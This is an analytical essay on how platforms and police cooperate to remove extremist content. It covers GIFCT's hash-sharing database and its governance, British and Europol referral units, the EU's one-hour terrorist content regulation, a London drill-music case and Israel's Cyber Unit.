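A member company that finds terrorist or violent extremist material on its service checks it against GIFCT's inclusion criteria, known as the taxonomy. If the material qualifies, the company computes a hash of it and adds the hash to the database. According to GIFCT, labels describe the type of content, any terrorist group connected with it and the behaviour it shows. The company shares no information about the user who posted the material. The database accepts both cryptographic and perceptual hashes, so one video may have several entries.

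Other members regularly check their content against the database. Members have different rules, so each decides what to do about a match, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026).

A company that allows violent footage in news reports can therefore leave a matching clip up. But a company could also delete every match without reviewing it, as Citron expected small firms to do. The database figures in GIFCT's last two annual reports do not include the number of matches, how many led to removals or how often a person reviewed the content first, so outsiders cannot tell how much independent judgement the members exercise.

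A member can object to an entry, and GIFCT and the other participating members can see the objection. At the end of 2025, only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, the same share as a year earlier, and nearly all of it expressed agreement. The entries may be sound, but reviewers with a queue to clear may also rarely assess another company's work. GIFCT acknowledged in its report for 2024 that it needed to address "barriers to participation".

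Members can also remove hashes from the database. They might do so after a routine review, after feedback from another member, or because extremists have started or stopped using a particular image. A company may also remove a hash because it no longer has the file, since privacy laws limit how long it can keep one. If the company deletes the file but leaves the hash in place, it can no longer recheck its decision, because nobody can rebuild the file from the hash. A mistake may then remain until someone uploads the same file elsewhere and a reviewer there objects.

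The person who made the file has no part in this process. GIFCT requires its members to consider users' appeals, so that person can contest the removal of a post on each platform, but the procedure GIFCT describes includes no way to challenge the hash itself.

### Christchurch

The gunman who attacked worshippers in Christchurch in March 2019 belonged to neither al-Qaeda nor Islamic State, so the original criteria did not allow members to share hashes of his video. Members created a separate label for it. GIFCT then adopted a general rule allowing members to share hashes of footage that attackers had livestreamed or recorded of their own violence.

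After the Christchurch attack, governments and the public demanded more from the companies, which promised to expand GIFCT and its resources. That October a man livestreamed an attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, modelled on the one in Christchurch. Douek reports that GIFCT's increased capacity was credited with keeping the Halle video from going viral. Governments announced plans for larger task forces to work with the database. As evidence that the companies had become more responsible, Monika Bickert of Facebook told a Senate committee that GIFCT had expanded its mandate and was "sharing a broader variety of violent incidents".

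Failures led to similar demands. In May 2022, Twitch cut off the livestream of a racist attack in Buffalo, New York, within two minutes, but copies spread on other services. *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* (Kramer, 2022) describes sharp press criticism, including complaints that not enough had changed since the Christchurch attack.

Adding the Christchurch video to the database corrected an inconsistency, because the reasons for sharing hashes of Islamic State's execution videos also applied to a white supremacist's recording of a massacre. The companies acted before writing the rule, which gave nobody a chance to object, but even a few days of consultation would have made sharing the hashes almost useless.

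Under this rule, the database has since expanded slightly beyond terrorism. GIFCT applies its incident labels to "terrorist or mass violence attacks", and the labelled incidents include a shooting at a bank in Louisville, one at a high school in Perry, Iowa, and a series of attacks in Memphis. GIFCT mentions no political motive in its descriptions of these three attacks. The label depends on who made the footage and what it shows, rather than on the attacker's motive.

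That extends GIFCT's original purpose, which was to counter terrorism. A decent argument for the extension is that a recording of a massacre can inspire imitators whatever the killer believed. The rule is also public and fairly tight. It covers only recordings of murder or attempted murder made by the attacker or an accomplice, so a bystander's video would not qualify. The three attacks together account for 3,747 hashes, less than 0.2% of the database.

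### Manifestos, links and the move away from the UN list

In 2021, GIFCT extended the database to cover attackers' manifestos, propaganda PDFs that carry a group's branding, and links to places that host material already covered by the criteria. It did so after outside experts and member companies made recommendations in a report.

GIFCT's main defence of this change is that its expansions help to address an "Islamist extremist-bias" in the wider counterterrorism field. A 2021 human rights assessment of GIFCT by the consultancy BSR had found that the UN list skewed the database towards Islamist content.

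The human rights review gave GIFCT a reason to enlarge its removal system, though such reviews are usually expected to restrain them. GIFCT could have reduced the bias by sharing fewer Islamist items, but that would have meant giving up hashes of material that the companies all wanted to remove. If the original list was unfair because of what it left out, adding the equivalent far-right material is a correction in the sense used here. The same argument would not support adding material that is merely hateful, because the list never covered hateful speech by jihadists' sympathisers either.

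Members have made little use of the new categories. At the end of 2025 the database contained about 200 distinct texts, or 0.05% of all distinct items. GIFCT gives no number for links, and in 2026 it was still planning to explore how members might share them. Text needed a new matching process, so ease does not explain why GIFCT added it. The small number of entries suggests that members found text less useful than pictures and video.

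A less conspicuous but more important change is that no single government list now determines who counts as a terrorist or violent extremist source. GIFCT says its criteria have moved from a narrow list to a "more flexible, behavior-based framework", though material must still come from such a source. Anyone could check whether a group was on the UN list, but the companies now judge in private whether a group is violent and extremist.

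This change also had good reasons behind it, since a company that relied on governments' lists would inherit their omissions and abuses. GIFCT published the new criteria, so the change passes the test of openness. But it removed the only limit that outsiders could easily check, and it did more than any other change to make later creep possible.

### What the database contains

GIFCT's figures for the end of 2024 and those in GIFCT's next report, which appeared in May 2026, are nearly the same.

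| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | about 2.3 million | about 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | about 408,000 | about 408,000 |
| Distinct images | about 330,000 | about 329,000 |
| Distinct videos | about 78,000 | about 79,000 |
| Distinct texts | about 200 | about 200 |
| Hashes with a behavioural label | 91% | 92% |
| Share of behavioural labels: glorification of terrorist acts | 75.94% | 75.62% |
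| Graphic violence | 16.65% | 16.02% |
| Recruitment and instruction | 5.27% | 6.29% |
| Imminent credible threats | 2.14% | 2.07% |
| Hashes with an incident label | 13% | 13% |
| Hashes with feedback | 2% | 2% |

The database holds nearly six hashes for every distinct item, because people crop, caption and re-encode files and members use several hashing methods. The number of hashes is therefore a poor guide to how much speech the database covers. Members added about 123,500 hashes in 2025 while the number of distinct items hardly changed, so most of the growth probably came from new versions of files already in the database. The figures for earlier years are less certain. GIFCT's *2023 Annual Transparency Report* (2025) put the number of distinct items at about 390,000, but the report for 2024 implies 370,000 for the same date.

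The incident labels show the same effect. One killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022 accounts for 119,764 hashes, more than the 90,772 for Christchurch. Together, Udaipur, Christchurch, Buffalo and Halle account for about 95% of the hashes with incident labels.

If each hash has one behavioural label, about 70% of the database was included because somebody decided it glorified terrorism. GIFCT says the criteria capture "high-severity content" on which members broadly agree. There is little dispute about a recording of a murder or a bomb-making manual, but glorification is much harder to define. The category could range from an Islamic State video celebrating a massacre to a portrait of a dead militant whom some of his countrymen consider a resistance fighter. Much of this material is lawful in the United States.

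None of this shows that the entries are wrong. The criteria require a terrorist or violent extremist source, which should exclude historians and newspapers. But no independent researcher can draw a sample of, say, 1,000 items labelled as glorification and count the mistakes.

### Incident response

When an attack has a significant online component, GIFCT can activate its Incident Response Framework, through which member companies exchange information. GIFCT's latest report lists five activations in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The summary of the 2024 report gives seven for that year, while the board chair's letter in the same report mentions four events. GIFCT (2026) announced another record in November 2026 but did not give the number.

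The framework was activated 14 times in 2025, up from five in 2024, to share information about attacks. But fewer of these activations allowed members to add hashes to the database. Four did in 2024 and only two in 2025, after stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow.

GIFCT revised the framework in September 2025, and it now has three types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident applies when an attacker has produced footage, and it permits hash sharing after a formal decision by GIFCT's board. A Digital Footprint Incident applies when an attacker left no footage but had a significant presence online. An Incident Advisory covers confused or drawn-out events. GIFCT says the revision expanded the framework's scope "to address a broader range of harms". Six of the eight activations listed from 10 September to the end of the year were advisories.

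Sharing a warning threatens speech less than sharing a hash, because a reviewer who receives a warning must still find a post and judge it. The greater risk is in what companies share about people. In 2025 a group of investigators from member companies concluded that hashes were no longer enough, because extremists move between services. GIFCT responded with a new non-disclosure agreement to help them exchange other kinds of information. In 2026 it planned to examine audio, links and "user journey mapping".

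GIFCT says this sharing respects human rights and the law. Its annual report does not make clear whether investigators may exchange details of particular accounts. If they may, a mistake could lead several companies to close the same lawful user's accounts, which would be closer to the effect of a bad listing than of a bad hash. Outsiders will find exchanges under a non-disclosure agreement much harder to follow than the database, which has published criteria and annual statistics.

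### Content cartels

Douek defines content cartels as arrangements in which platforms work together to remove content or people "without adequate oversight". Douek is concerned with the spread of cooperation between companies, rather than the spread of restrictions to new kinds of speech that Citron describes. Acting together protects each company from being singled out over a difficult decision, and it relieves public pressure without making the companies more accountable.

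She describes a recurring pattern. People identify a danger that companies could handle better together, and others raise concerns about free speech. The seriousness of the danger eventually outweighs those concerns, on the understanding that the arrangement will stay narrow. Then somebody proposes the same arrangement for a different danger.

In each of her examples, somebody used an existing system as an argument for removing something else. The last two sections found little direct evidence of this kind. The Senate Intelligence Committee cited the American system for child abuse images when it called for more cooperation against foreign interference in elections. A report from New York University held up PhotoDNA and GIFCT as models for a permanent task force on disinformation. Others called for a database like GIFCT's for deepfakes. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told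 Congress that GIFCT had been "somewhat successful" and that it was time for "a much more ambitious coordinating body".

The outcome was less alarming than the proposals. Companies did exchange information about influence campaigns, and sometimes removed linked accounts at the same time, but they did so outside GIFCT. GIFCT has not added disinformation or deepfakes as categories in its database, and it last widened the database's criteria in 2021. The precedent made it easier to argue for new arrangements, but it did not open the existing database to new subjects.

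Douek wants the companies to keep cooperating, because extremists use several services at once and small companies cannot build everything themselves. More competition between platforms would not solve either problem. She proposes oversight by outsiders, which seems right, although it is less clear how much harm the present arrangement does.

Companies can leave GIFCT, and members choose their own response to a match, so "cartel" is a strong word for the group. X (formerly Twitter) left in 2025, saying that it wanted to focus on its internal safety work. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of that year, up from four in 2017, and 44 by November 2026. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists the seven that joined in 2025 as Anthropic, SoundCloud, Roblox, TikTok, GitHub, Snap and 4D Hype.

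Many members do not use the database. GIFCT lists 23 companies and services that have connected to it or are in the process of doing so. None of the seven newcomers is on the list, including Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. But the 23 do include Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and LinkedIn, so a video wrongly hashed by one of them could also be flagged on most of the obvious alternatives.

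Companies can now remove hashes from the database, and may always have been able to, although critics have charged that they could only add them. GIFCT reported that the total fell slightly during 2024 because members had reviewed their entries and deleted some. It does not publish the number of deletions. For 2025, it gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes added and the net increase, which can only be right if members removed almost none that year.

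GIFCT's staff have said that they tried to avoid scope creep. GIFCT has added no new category since 2021, which is stronger evidence than the statement. It has also let outsiders examine its criteria. In 2024, researchers from START, an American consortium that studies terrorism, led a review with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* says that the recommendations aimed to make the database more transparent and accurate, and that GIFCT intended to carry them out during 2025. The share of hashes with feedback was still 2% at the end of that year.

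### Who governs GIFCT

For its first few years, the member companies ran the database together. GIFCT's *Transparency Report 2022* (2022) records that GIFCT staff had taken over management and oversight by then. The staff answer to an Operating Board on which three founders, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, have permanent seats. The board provides the operating budget and decides whether footage of an attack qualifies for hash sharing.

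BSR's assessment had recommended adding companies other than the founders to GIFCT's board. Rule changes in 2024 let members elect up to two, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. In November 2026 GIFCT said it was opening another elected seat. If members fill all three seats, the founders will have half the votes instead of a majority. GIFCT also made membership fees compulsory in 2025, which may reduce its dependence on the founders' money. These reforms give more technology companies a say in how GIFCT is run, but not the people whose posts the companies remove.

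Outsiders have advised GIFCT through its Independent Advisory Committee. In August 2026, GIFCT's *Governance* page listed ten members from civil society, six governments (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand), the European Union's home affairs department and a UN counterterrorism body. Governments had to be in the minority, could not chair the committee, and had to belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, whose member states have pledged to support human rights online.

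Governments did approach the companies, as the executive had expected, but they were given seats on a committee and no access to the database. The requirement to belong to the coalition also kept out states such as Russia and China. This is a sensible safeguard against the most obvious abuse, although member governments could still press for the removal of lawful speech.

The committee could advise the board and publish an annual report, but it could not overrule the board's decisions, and the board controlled its membership. On 18 November 2026 GIFCT announced that a new Independent Advisory Council would replace the committee, which it described as a "more flexible, integrated, and expertise-driven model". Closer involvement could give outside experts more influence over the criteria, but it could also make them less independent, particularly if the council lacks the committee's civil society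 majority, non-governmental chair or public annual report.

Another outside check has already moved inside the organisation. BSR used to review the human rights commitments of companies that wanted to join, helping with 11 reviews in 2024 and five in 2025. GIFCT's staff were due to take over the work in 2026. BSR was never fully independent, since it worked in partnership with GIFCT, but it had less reason than GIFCT's staff to want more members.

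## Police units that ask platforms to remove content: Britain and the European Union

GIFCT keeps governments out of its database, but police can ask a company directly to remove a post. Britain created the first specialist unit for this in 2010, and Europol opened its EU Internet Referral Unit in July 2015. Both work mainly through referrals, which are non-binding requests. Since June 2022, authorities in the European Union have also been able to issue binding removal orders for terrorist content. The German figures suggest that police there still prefer referrals to binding orders.

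### From the officer's screen to the platform's decision

A Europol referral starts with a link that an officer finds by searching public websites or receives from a member state. According to Europol's *2021 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2022), the officer examines the material and checks it against the list of crimes in Europol's founding regulation, the EU's 2017 directive on terrorism and the platform's terms of service. If the officer decides to refer it, the link goes into an application called IRMa. National police units use IRMa too, so it can prevent two units from reporting the same post, or one unit from having evidence removed while another is watching it. The company then receives the link, the officer's assessment and a request to review the material.

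A court asked to ban a publication would ask which law it broke and whether a narrower measure would be enough. It would give reasons, and somebody could appeal. A police referral avoids all of this because, in Europol's words, it "does not constitute an enforceable act". The officer has considered the law, but nobody independent checks the officer's view. The company's moderator instead decides whether the post breaks the terms of service, which can forbid lawful speech. The person who wrote the post may be able to complain to the company, but may never learn that the police were involved.

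British officers also check the material against the law before they contact the website, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Together, We're Tackling Online Terrorism*. They have a formal alternative under section 3 of the Terrorism Act 2006, which lets a constable serve a notice on a website. A publisher that fails to comply within two working days may be treated as endorsing the material. Officials told Parliament in 2013 that they did not need this power.

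The companies' cooperation may be less voluntary than it looks. In *Informal Internet Censorship*, Jim Killock of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, points out that European law protected hosting companies from liability only for illegal material they did not know about. He argues that a detailed police notice could give a company "actual knowledge" and so end that protection. A company that refuses a referral therefore takes a legal risk to defend somebody else's post that usually earns it nothing.

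### The police case for asking

Most of the large platforms are American, and a British or French court order is hard to enforce in the United States, where much extremist propaganda is lawful. A prosecution also takes months, while police can send a referral within minutes of an attack. A company that thinks the police are wrong can leave the post up, which it could not do with a court order. On this view, the informal process protects speech because the company makes the final decision.

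The work also helps detectives. In Counter Terrorism Policing's *Specialist unit tackles online extremism*, Commander Clarke Jarrett says the unit's officers are increasingly able to investigate the people behind the material. The British police say reports from the public helped with 400 investigations in just under a year, though they don't say how many ended in a conviction.

This argument is strongest for a new execution video or a live attack, where the material is easy to recognise and every hour matters. It is much weaker for an ambiguous post that has been online for weeks, because a day's delay would do little harm and asking informally mainly saves the police the trouble of justifying the request.

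### Volumes and removal rates

Companies removed 30,000 items at the British unit's request in 2014 and 55,000 in 2015, according to figures in Counter Terror Business. By autumn 2017 the total since 2010 had reached 299,121. Police Professional's *Internet firms take down 300,000 items thanks to specialist UK anti-terror unit* reported that the pace had slowed as companies did more of the work themselves. A later police statement gives a total of 310,000, so the unit had added about 11,000 removals since autumn 2017, a fifth of its 2015 figure.

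The unit's published figures still concern terrorism. The police reported more extreme right-wing material, but that was already within the unit's job. If spare capacity alone caused censorship creep, the unit would probably have started looking for new subjects at this point.

These figures count removals but not the requests that companies refused, so they don't show how often requests succeed. Outsiders can examine hardly any of the requests. A few companies send the notices they receive to Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests. Open Rights Group's *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit/Lumen reports* found about 19 from the British unit: eight to Google, eight to Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, and three to Twitter. One notice can cover several posts, but 19 notices are still a tiny sample of the requests from a unit that claims more than 300,000 removals.

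Europol announced that in its first year, its unit processed more than 11,000 messages on 31 platforms in eight languages, and that companies removed 91.4% of the material. By late 2018, EU commissioners were reporting a total of 77,000 requests and a success rate of 84%. A high rate could mean that Europol's officers choose carefully, or that moderators defer to the police. The rate doesn't show which, because no independent reviewer checked a sample of the posts.

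### New subjects at Europol

Migrant smuggling is the clearest case of a referral unit taking on a subject unrelated to its original purpose, although EU leaders asked Europol to do this work before the unit opened. On 12 March 2015, European ministers ordered Europol to create the unit to reduce the impact of online content promoting terrorism and violent extremism. On 23 April, after a series of drownings in the Mediterranean, EU leaders called on Europol to find content that smugglers used to attract migrants and request its removal. The unit opened in July and took on the smuggling work in 2016.

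The leaders therefore decided to widen the unit's work before it had sent any referrals, so its success can't have been the reason. The existing plans for the unit may still have influenced them, since it is easier to add a task to a unit that is already being built than to set up a new one. But the pressure came from a separate crisis, and the leaders applied it in public.

The volumes were small at first. According to press reports in 2018, the unit found 172 smuggling accounts or posts in 2016 and 693 in 2017. It referred about 80% of what it found, and companies removed about 80% of what it referred, which implies roughly 440 removals in 2017. Europol's smuggling centre gave a larger figure of 1,150 suspect accounts in 2016, up from 148 in 2015, but this counts accounts reported to the centre, whether or not the centre asked a company to remove them.

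By 2021 Europol was referring advertisements for illegal travel and forged passports or visas, and it ran a special campaign against posts offering passage from Belarus. These are ordinary crimes, and few people would defend advertising them. But Europol checks the material against a 2002 directive on helping people enter the EU illegally, which covers helping someone cross a border even without a profit motive. The directive allows member states to exempt humanitarian help but does not require them to. An officer could therefore put a volunteer's advice to refugees in the same category as a smuggler's price list.

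The unit was set up to deal with terrorism, which plainly does not include smuggling. EU leaders announced the extension to smuggling, which gives it some democratic backing, although there was little time for anybody to object. It is better described as an open policy decision to reuse a tool than as hidden, gradual expansion. Further extensions are now easy because Europol's 2016 regulation permits referrals for terrorism and for other crimes on its list when people commit or promote them online.

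The other large addition was right-wing extremism. Europol set up a specialist team for it in October 2021, after requests from ministers in 2019 and a new counterterrorism plan. The team gave priority to groups banned under national law and to material about attacks. The 2015 mandate already covered violent extremism of any kind, so the new team looks like a correction to Europol's earlier concentration on jihadist groups, which GIFCT had shared.

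The Commission also helped to produce a "knowledge package" of violent right-wing groups, symbols and manifestos, with contributions from member states and researchers, and presented it to companies in November 2021. Such a list can influence far more decisions than individual referrals can, because moderators can apply it to posts that no police officer has seen.

Even within terrorism, the choice of targets is political. In 2021 Europol gave priority to propaganda from three groups, one of which was Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, whose leader became president of Syria in January 2025. On 27 May 2025 Europol organised a campaign against propaganda aimed at children, and officers referred more than 2,000 links. Albanian Daily News' *Europol Coordinates Operation against Terrorist Content Online Targeting Minors* mentions the use of pictures of wounded or dead children from conflict zones to provoke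 a desire for revenge. Newspapers and aid agencies use such pictures too, so whether legitimate material is removed depends largely on whether the officer and the moderator look at the context.

### The notices to the Internet Archive

In April 2019 the Internet Archive, an American non-profit library of websites, books and recordings, reported that it had received notices in one week that wrongly identified more than 550 of its web addresses as terrorist propaganda. These included pages for Project Gutenberg, a collection of out-of-copyright books, as well as scholarly articles and American government broadcasts.

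The notices came from a Europol email address, and the Archive at first blamed Europol. It then published a correction. France's national referral unit had chosen the links and sent them through IRMa, the application Europol runs for member states. Europol told the Archive that it played no part in the criteria national units used to assess content.

The French police are much more likely to have sent the Project Gutenberg links in a faulty batch than in an attempt at censorship. But a person is supposed to assess each item before it is sent, and anyone who had opened these pages would have seen the mistake. IRMa made it easy for a national unit to send hundreds of links under Europol's name without Europol checking them. The shared system reduced the work of sending a referral but not the work of reviewing one, which fell to the recipient.

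Police defend referrals on the assumption that companies will check them and object to mistakes. The Archive's staff did so, and the episode is known only because they also told the public. A small company with no lawyer might have deleted everything on the list. The police did have reason to contact the Archive, since jihadists store propaganda there. In 2021 Europol held another referral campaign devoted to the site.

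The mistake came just before the European Parliament was due to vote on a law requiring companies to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The Archive argued that the law would force it to take reported pages down automatically and review them afterwards.

### The one-hour law

The law became Regulation 2021/784, which took effect on 7 June 2022. It covers material that incites terrorist offences. This includes material that glorifies them, but only if the authority connects the praise with a danger that someone will commit one. The law also covers material that invites people to commit such an offence or join a terrorist group, gives instructions for weapons or attacks, or threatens an attack.

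Under the law, material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, does not count as terrorist content. The law also protects "polemic or controversial views" in public debate. The Commission's 2018 draft protected journalism and research only in its preamble. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) then gave Parliament a legal opinion that identified risks in the draft and suggested more safeguards. Legislators later moved the protection for journalism and research into the binding text.

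Each member state chooses an authority, which can be a police force, to issue removal orders. An order must identify the exact link and explain why the material qualifies. If the authority has never sent the company an order before, it must normally explain the procedure 12 hours in advance. Once the company receives the order, it has one hour to comply. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

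If the company is based in another member state, the authority there receives a copy of the order and can examine it within 72 hours on its own initiative. The company or the person who posted the material can also request an examination within 48 hours. If that authority finds a serious or obvious breach of the law or of fundamental rights, the order loses its effect and the company must restore the post. Companies and users can also challenge an order in the courts of the country that issued it, as *Regulating online terrorist content* explains.

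| | Referral | Removal order |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The platform's own rules | The Regulation's definition of terrorist content |
| Deadline | None | One hour |
| Can the company decline? | Yes | Only if it cannot comply, for instance because the order contains an obvious error |
| Exemption for journalism, art and research | Only if the platform's rules have one | Yes |
| Review by a second country | None | Possible if the company is based there |
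| Challenge in court | No enforceable act to challenge | Yes, in the issuing country |

The protections in the right-hand column mostly apply after the post has been removed. An order is legally binding without a judge's approval, but it comes with reasons, and a person can contest it.

### How authorities have used it

Governments were slow to start applying the law. In January 2023 the European Commission began legal action against member states that had not met obligations such as naming their authorities, and it had closed 11 of the cases by that December. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) counted at least 349 removal orders by the end of 2023. Agence Europe (2024) reported that the number rose, particularly in Germany, after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Commission used information from governments, Europol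 and the companies to conclude that the law had helped to limit the spread of terrorist content. That information is useful evidence of what they did, but all of them had an interest in showing that the system worked.

Germany's federal criminal police issued 482 removal orders in 2024 and only 245 in 2025, though the amount of terrorist content had not halved. According to the regulator's own account, Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), companies were removing more of this content after a referral, so the police had less need to order its removal. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* (2026) reports that the number of German referrals was rising rapidly.

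Companies failed to carry out only 0.8% of the German orders in 2025, or about two. This figure measures compliance and doesn't show whether the police were right to issue the orders. Of the 245 orders, 203 went to companies outside Germany. Where those companies are based elsewhere in the EU, review by a second country could be an important check. Police in Ireland, where several large platforms have their European headquarters, issued their first order in 2025 and no others that year, according to the Irish Examiner's *Gardaí issued first removal order under EU terrorist content regulation*.

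A low number of appeals would not prove that orders are accurate either. In its January 2026 report on the Regulation, FRA finds that people face practical obstacles to obtaining a remedy and have limited incentives to seek one. An Islamic State supporter is unlikely to go to court under his own name. Someone who has lost a lawful post would probably write another rather than sue a foreign police force.

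The German evidence suggests that binding law has expanded the informal practice. Police now ask first and order removal only if that fails, so the law's definition, exemptions and right to challenge apply only to a minority of cases. The possibility of an order may also make companies more willing to agree. The Commission's 2018 draft would have gone further by requiring companies to have procedures for assessing referrals quickly. Legislators dropped that article, but the preamble to the final law says that referrals should remain available alongside orders.

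In July 2023 Europol introduced PERCI, a platform that transmits both removal orders and referrals. A shared platform can prevent duplication and record what each authority sent, which the old exchange of emails did poorly. But infrastructure built for a law with safeguards also makes it easier to send requests without those safeguards.

There is some evidence on the other side. A company that doubts a referral can now ask the police to issue an order instead, which would require them to show that the material meets the legal definition. The law has not been extended to smuggling, hate speech or disinformation. It has also weakened the argument that referrals are faster, because an authority can now order removal within an hour. The remaining arguments for referrals are that they need less paperwork and can cover "violent extremist" material that falls outside the law's definition of terrorist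 content.

In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) said it would strengthen voluntary cooperation with companies and consider revising the Regulation after an evaluation due that year.

### A drill track in London

Britain had left the EU before the Regulation took effect, and its police continued to make informal requests about subjects other than terrorism. In January 2022 an Instagram account that promoted British music posted a clip of "Secrets Not Safe", a new drill track by the rapper Chinx (OS). Drill is a style of rap made largely by young Black Londoners, and its lyrics sometimes refer to real feuds. The Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, which owns Instagram, and asked it to review all posts containing the track. They described recent gang violence, including murders, and said they feared retaliation.

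Meta's specialists decided that the lyrics, which mentioned a 2017 shooting, contained a "veiled threat". They removed the clip and 52 other posts of the track, including the rapper's own. Automated systems then removed the track another 112 times. One email led to 165 removals because Meta could apply a single judgement to every copy it recognised.

Users could not normally appeal decisions made by Meta's specialists, but an error allowed this account-holder to do so. An ordinary reviewer found no violation and restored the clip. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta removed it again. Meta notified the user of both removals but did not mention the police.

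Meta referred the case to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews its decisions, and the Board overturned the removal in November 2022. It found that Meta lacked enough evidence of a credible threat and had relied too heavily on the police's account. It also criticised the channels for police requests as haphazard and opaque, because Meta did not require officers to meet any minimum standard of justification.

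The Board learned through a freedom of information request that the Metropolitan Police had asked social media and streaming companies to review music 286 times from June 2021 to May 2022. Every request concerned drill. Companies removed material in 255 cases, or 89%. Meta did so less often than the others, in 14 of 21 cases, or 67%.

That 89% is close to the 91.4% that Europol reported for its first year of terrorism referrals. An independent body examined only one drill case in detail, and it decided that the material should have stayed up. The case shows that a high removal rate is weak evidence that the requests were justified. It doesn't prove that the other 254 removals were wrong, and the police had real murders to worry about.

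The drill requests are an example of the method spreading beyond extremist content. They did not come from the counter-terrorism unit, and there is no sign that anybody cited that unit's success as a reason for making them. Police chiefs had publicly urged YouTube to remove drill videos as early as 2018, so the policy was known, although its scale was not. The extension was easy because no statute had to change. Officers only had to email a platform and cite a rule against threats that was vague enough to cover a song.

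### The proposed new mandate for Europol

On 24 June 2026 the Commission proposed replacing Europol's founding regulation. The plan would double the agency's staff and give it about €3 billion, according to *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026). Documents listed by the Austrian Parliament show that governments were still discussing the proposal in October.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of more than 50 organisations, had objected before the text appeared. The Commission had suggested adding sabotage, hybrid threats (hostile acts by states that stop short of war) and information manipulation to Europol's work. EDRi (2025) replied that much of what these terms cover is not criminal, that governments already use sabotage laws against climate protesters, and that Europol could become a "ministry of truth". It also criticised the existing referral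 unit for pressing companies to delete material whose legality no court has assessed, while bearing no responsibility for the result. It wanted the unit closed unless it complied with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) answers part of this objection. In its articles, a "hybrid dimension" is a feature of crimes that Europol already deals with, so a false story spread by a foreign state would not become a matter for Europol just because it was manipulative. Europol would still have no coercive powers. But the proposal does not provide the independent check on referrals that EDRi wanted. It also adds gender-based violence to Europol's list of crimes, and the present law allows referrals for any listed crime with an online element. The articles on the new specialist centres mention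 referrals only for terrorism, violent extremism and online crises, but those articles are not exhaustive.

Critics have concentrated on other serious subjects in the plan since its publication, and the provisions on referrals have received less attention than they deserve. A statement in EDRi's *Proposed Europol reform dangerously erodes privacy, automates surveillance, and sidelines oversight* (2026) concerns police databases and the reduced role of the EU's data protection supervisor, as does much of Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026).

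The most significant one concerns an "online crisis situation", which the proposal defines as the spread of content from a current or recent event that shows harm to life or physical integrity, or that calls for imminent harm. The definition does not require a terrorist motive and, unlike GIFCT's rule for livestreamed attacks, would cover a bystander's footage. In such a crisis, Europol could send referrals and give companies the information they need to find posts and accounts. It would do this through a permanent exchange system, which would also handle notifications under the terrorist content law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on platforms.

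There are good reasons for police to have a fast way to request removals during a massacre, and companies could still refuse the requests. But a witness's video may be the best evidence of what happened, including what the police did. Regulation 2021/784 would protect the video from a removal order if the witness had published it as journalism, but that exemption does not bind a company responding to a referral.

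## Israel's Cyber Unit and Meta

Unlike the British police and Europol, Israel's Cyber Unit reports posts about a conflict to which its own state is a party. Most of its referrals go to Meta, and human rights groups have collected many examples of lawful posts about Palestinians that disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. The three competing explanations are that Israel asked for the removals, that Meta's tools handle Arabic badly, and that Meta's own rule on dangerous organisations covers too much speech.

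### What the unit does

The unit belongs to the State Attorney's Office, Israel's public prosecution service, which set it up in September 2015 to confront "crime and terror in cyberspace". A 2017 law lets prosecutors ask a judge to block certain material, including child abuse images and the online activity of terrorist organisations. That law does not cover incitement or threats by individuals, and bills that would have let courts order the removal of such posts never passed. The unit therefore asks platforms to act under their own rules.

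The judgment of Israel's High Court of Justice in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office* (2021) describes how the Cyber Unit refers posts to platforms. A government body, usually a security agency, sends the unit a post. An examiner checks whether it appears to break Israeli criminal law, and a lawyer checks again. The unit may refer the post only if it also breaks the platform's terms, there is a further reason to act (such as its severity or potential to spread), and the public interest in reporting it outweighs freedom of expression. The State Attorney must approve any referral that would expand the unit's work. Staff may not present a referral as a demand.

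This procedure is stricter on paper than Britain's, but nobody outside the government checks the result, and the unit had not published the procedure when the court ruled.

About 99% of the reports in 2018 concerned terrorism or violence. The rest of the unit's work covers harm to children, sexual images, threats against civil servants and fake accounts during elections. In 2019 the courts' administration adopted its own procedure for having the unit help remove posts that endanger or humiliate judges. The unit's founding purpose was so broad that almost any crime fits it, so very little of its work could count as creep under the first test. In 2020 the majority of an official commission recommended also allowing referrals of posts that break no criminal law. The court cited that recommendation in the unit's favour, as a sign that its existing practice was comparatively modest.

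The figures below for the years up to 2019 come from the judgment. The later ones come from a December 2023 report by Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, which took the figures in the last row from press reports.

| Period | Requests | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,241 | 76.5% |
| 2017 | 12,351 | 88% |
| 2018 | 14,283 | about 92% |
| 2019 | 19,606 | about 90% |
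| 2021 | 5,990 | 82% |
| 7 October to mid-November 2023 | 9,500 | 94% |

The court noted that one report can contain hundreds of links, so the rows may not all be in the same unit. Around 90% of the 2021 requests went to Facebook and Instagram. Meta's transparency figures for that year show only 291 items restricted in Israel, because they count removals under local law but not posts that Meta removed under its own rules after a government request.

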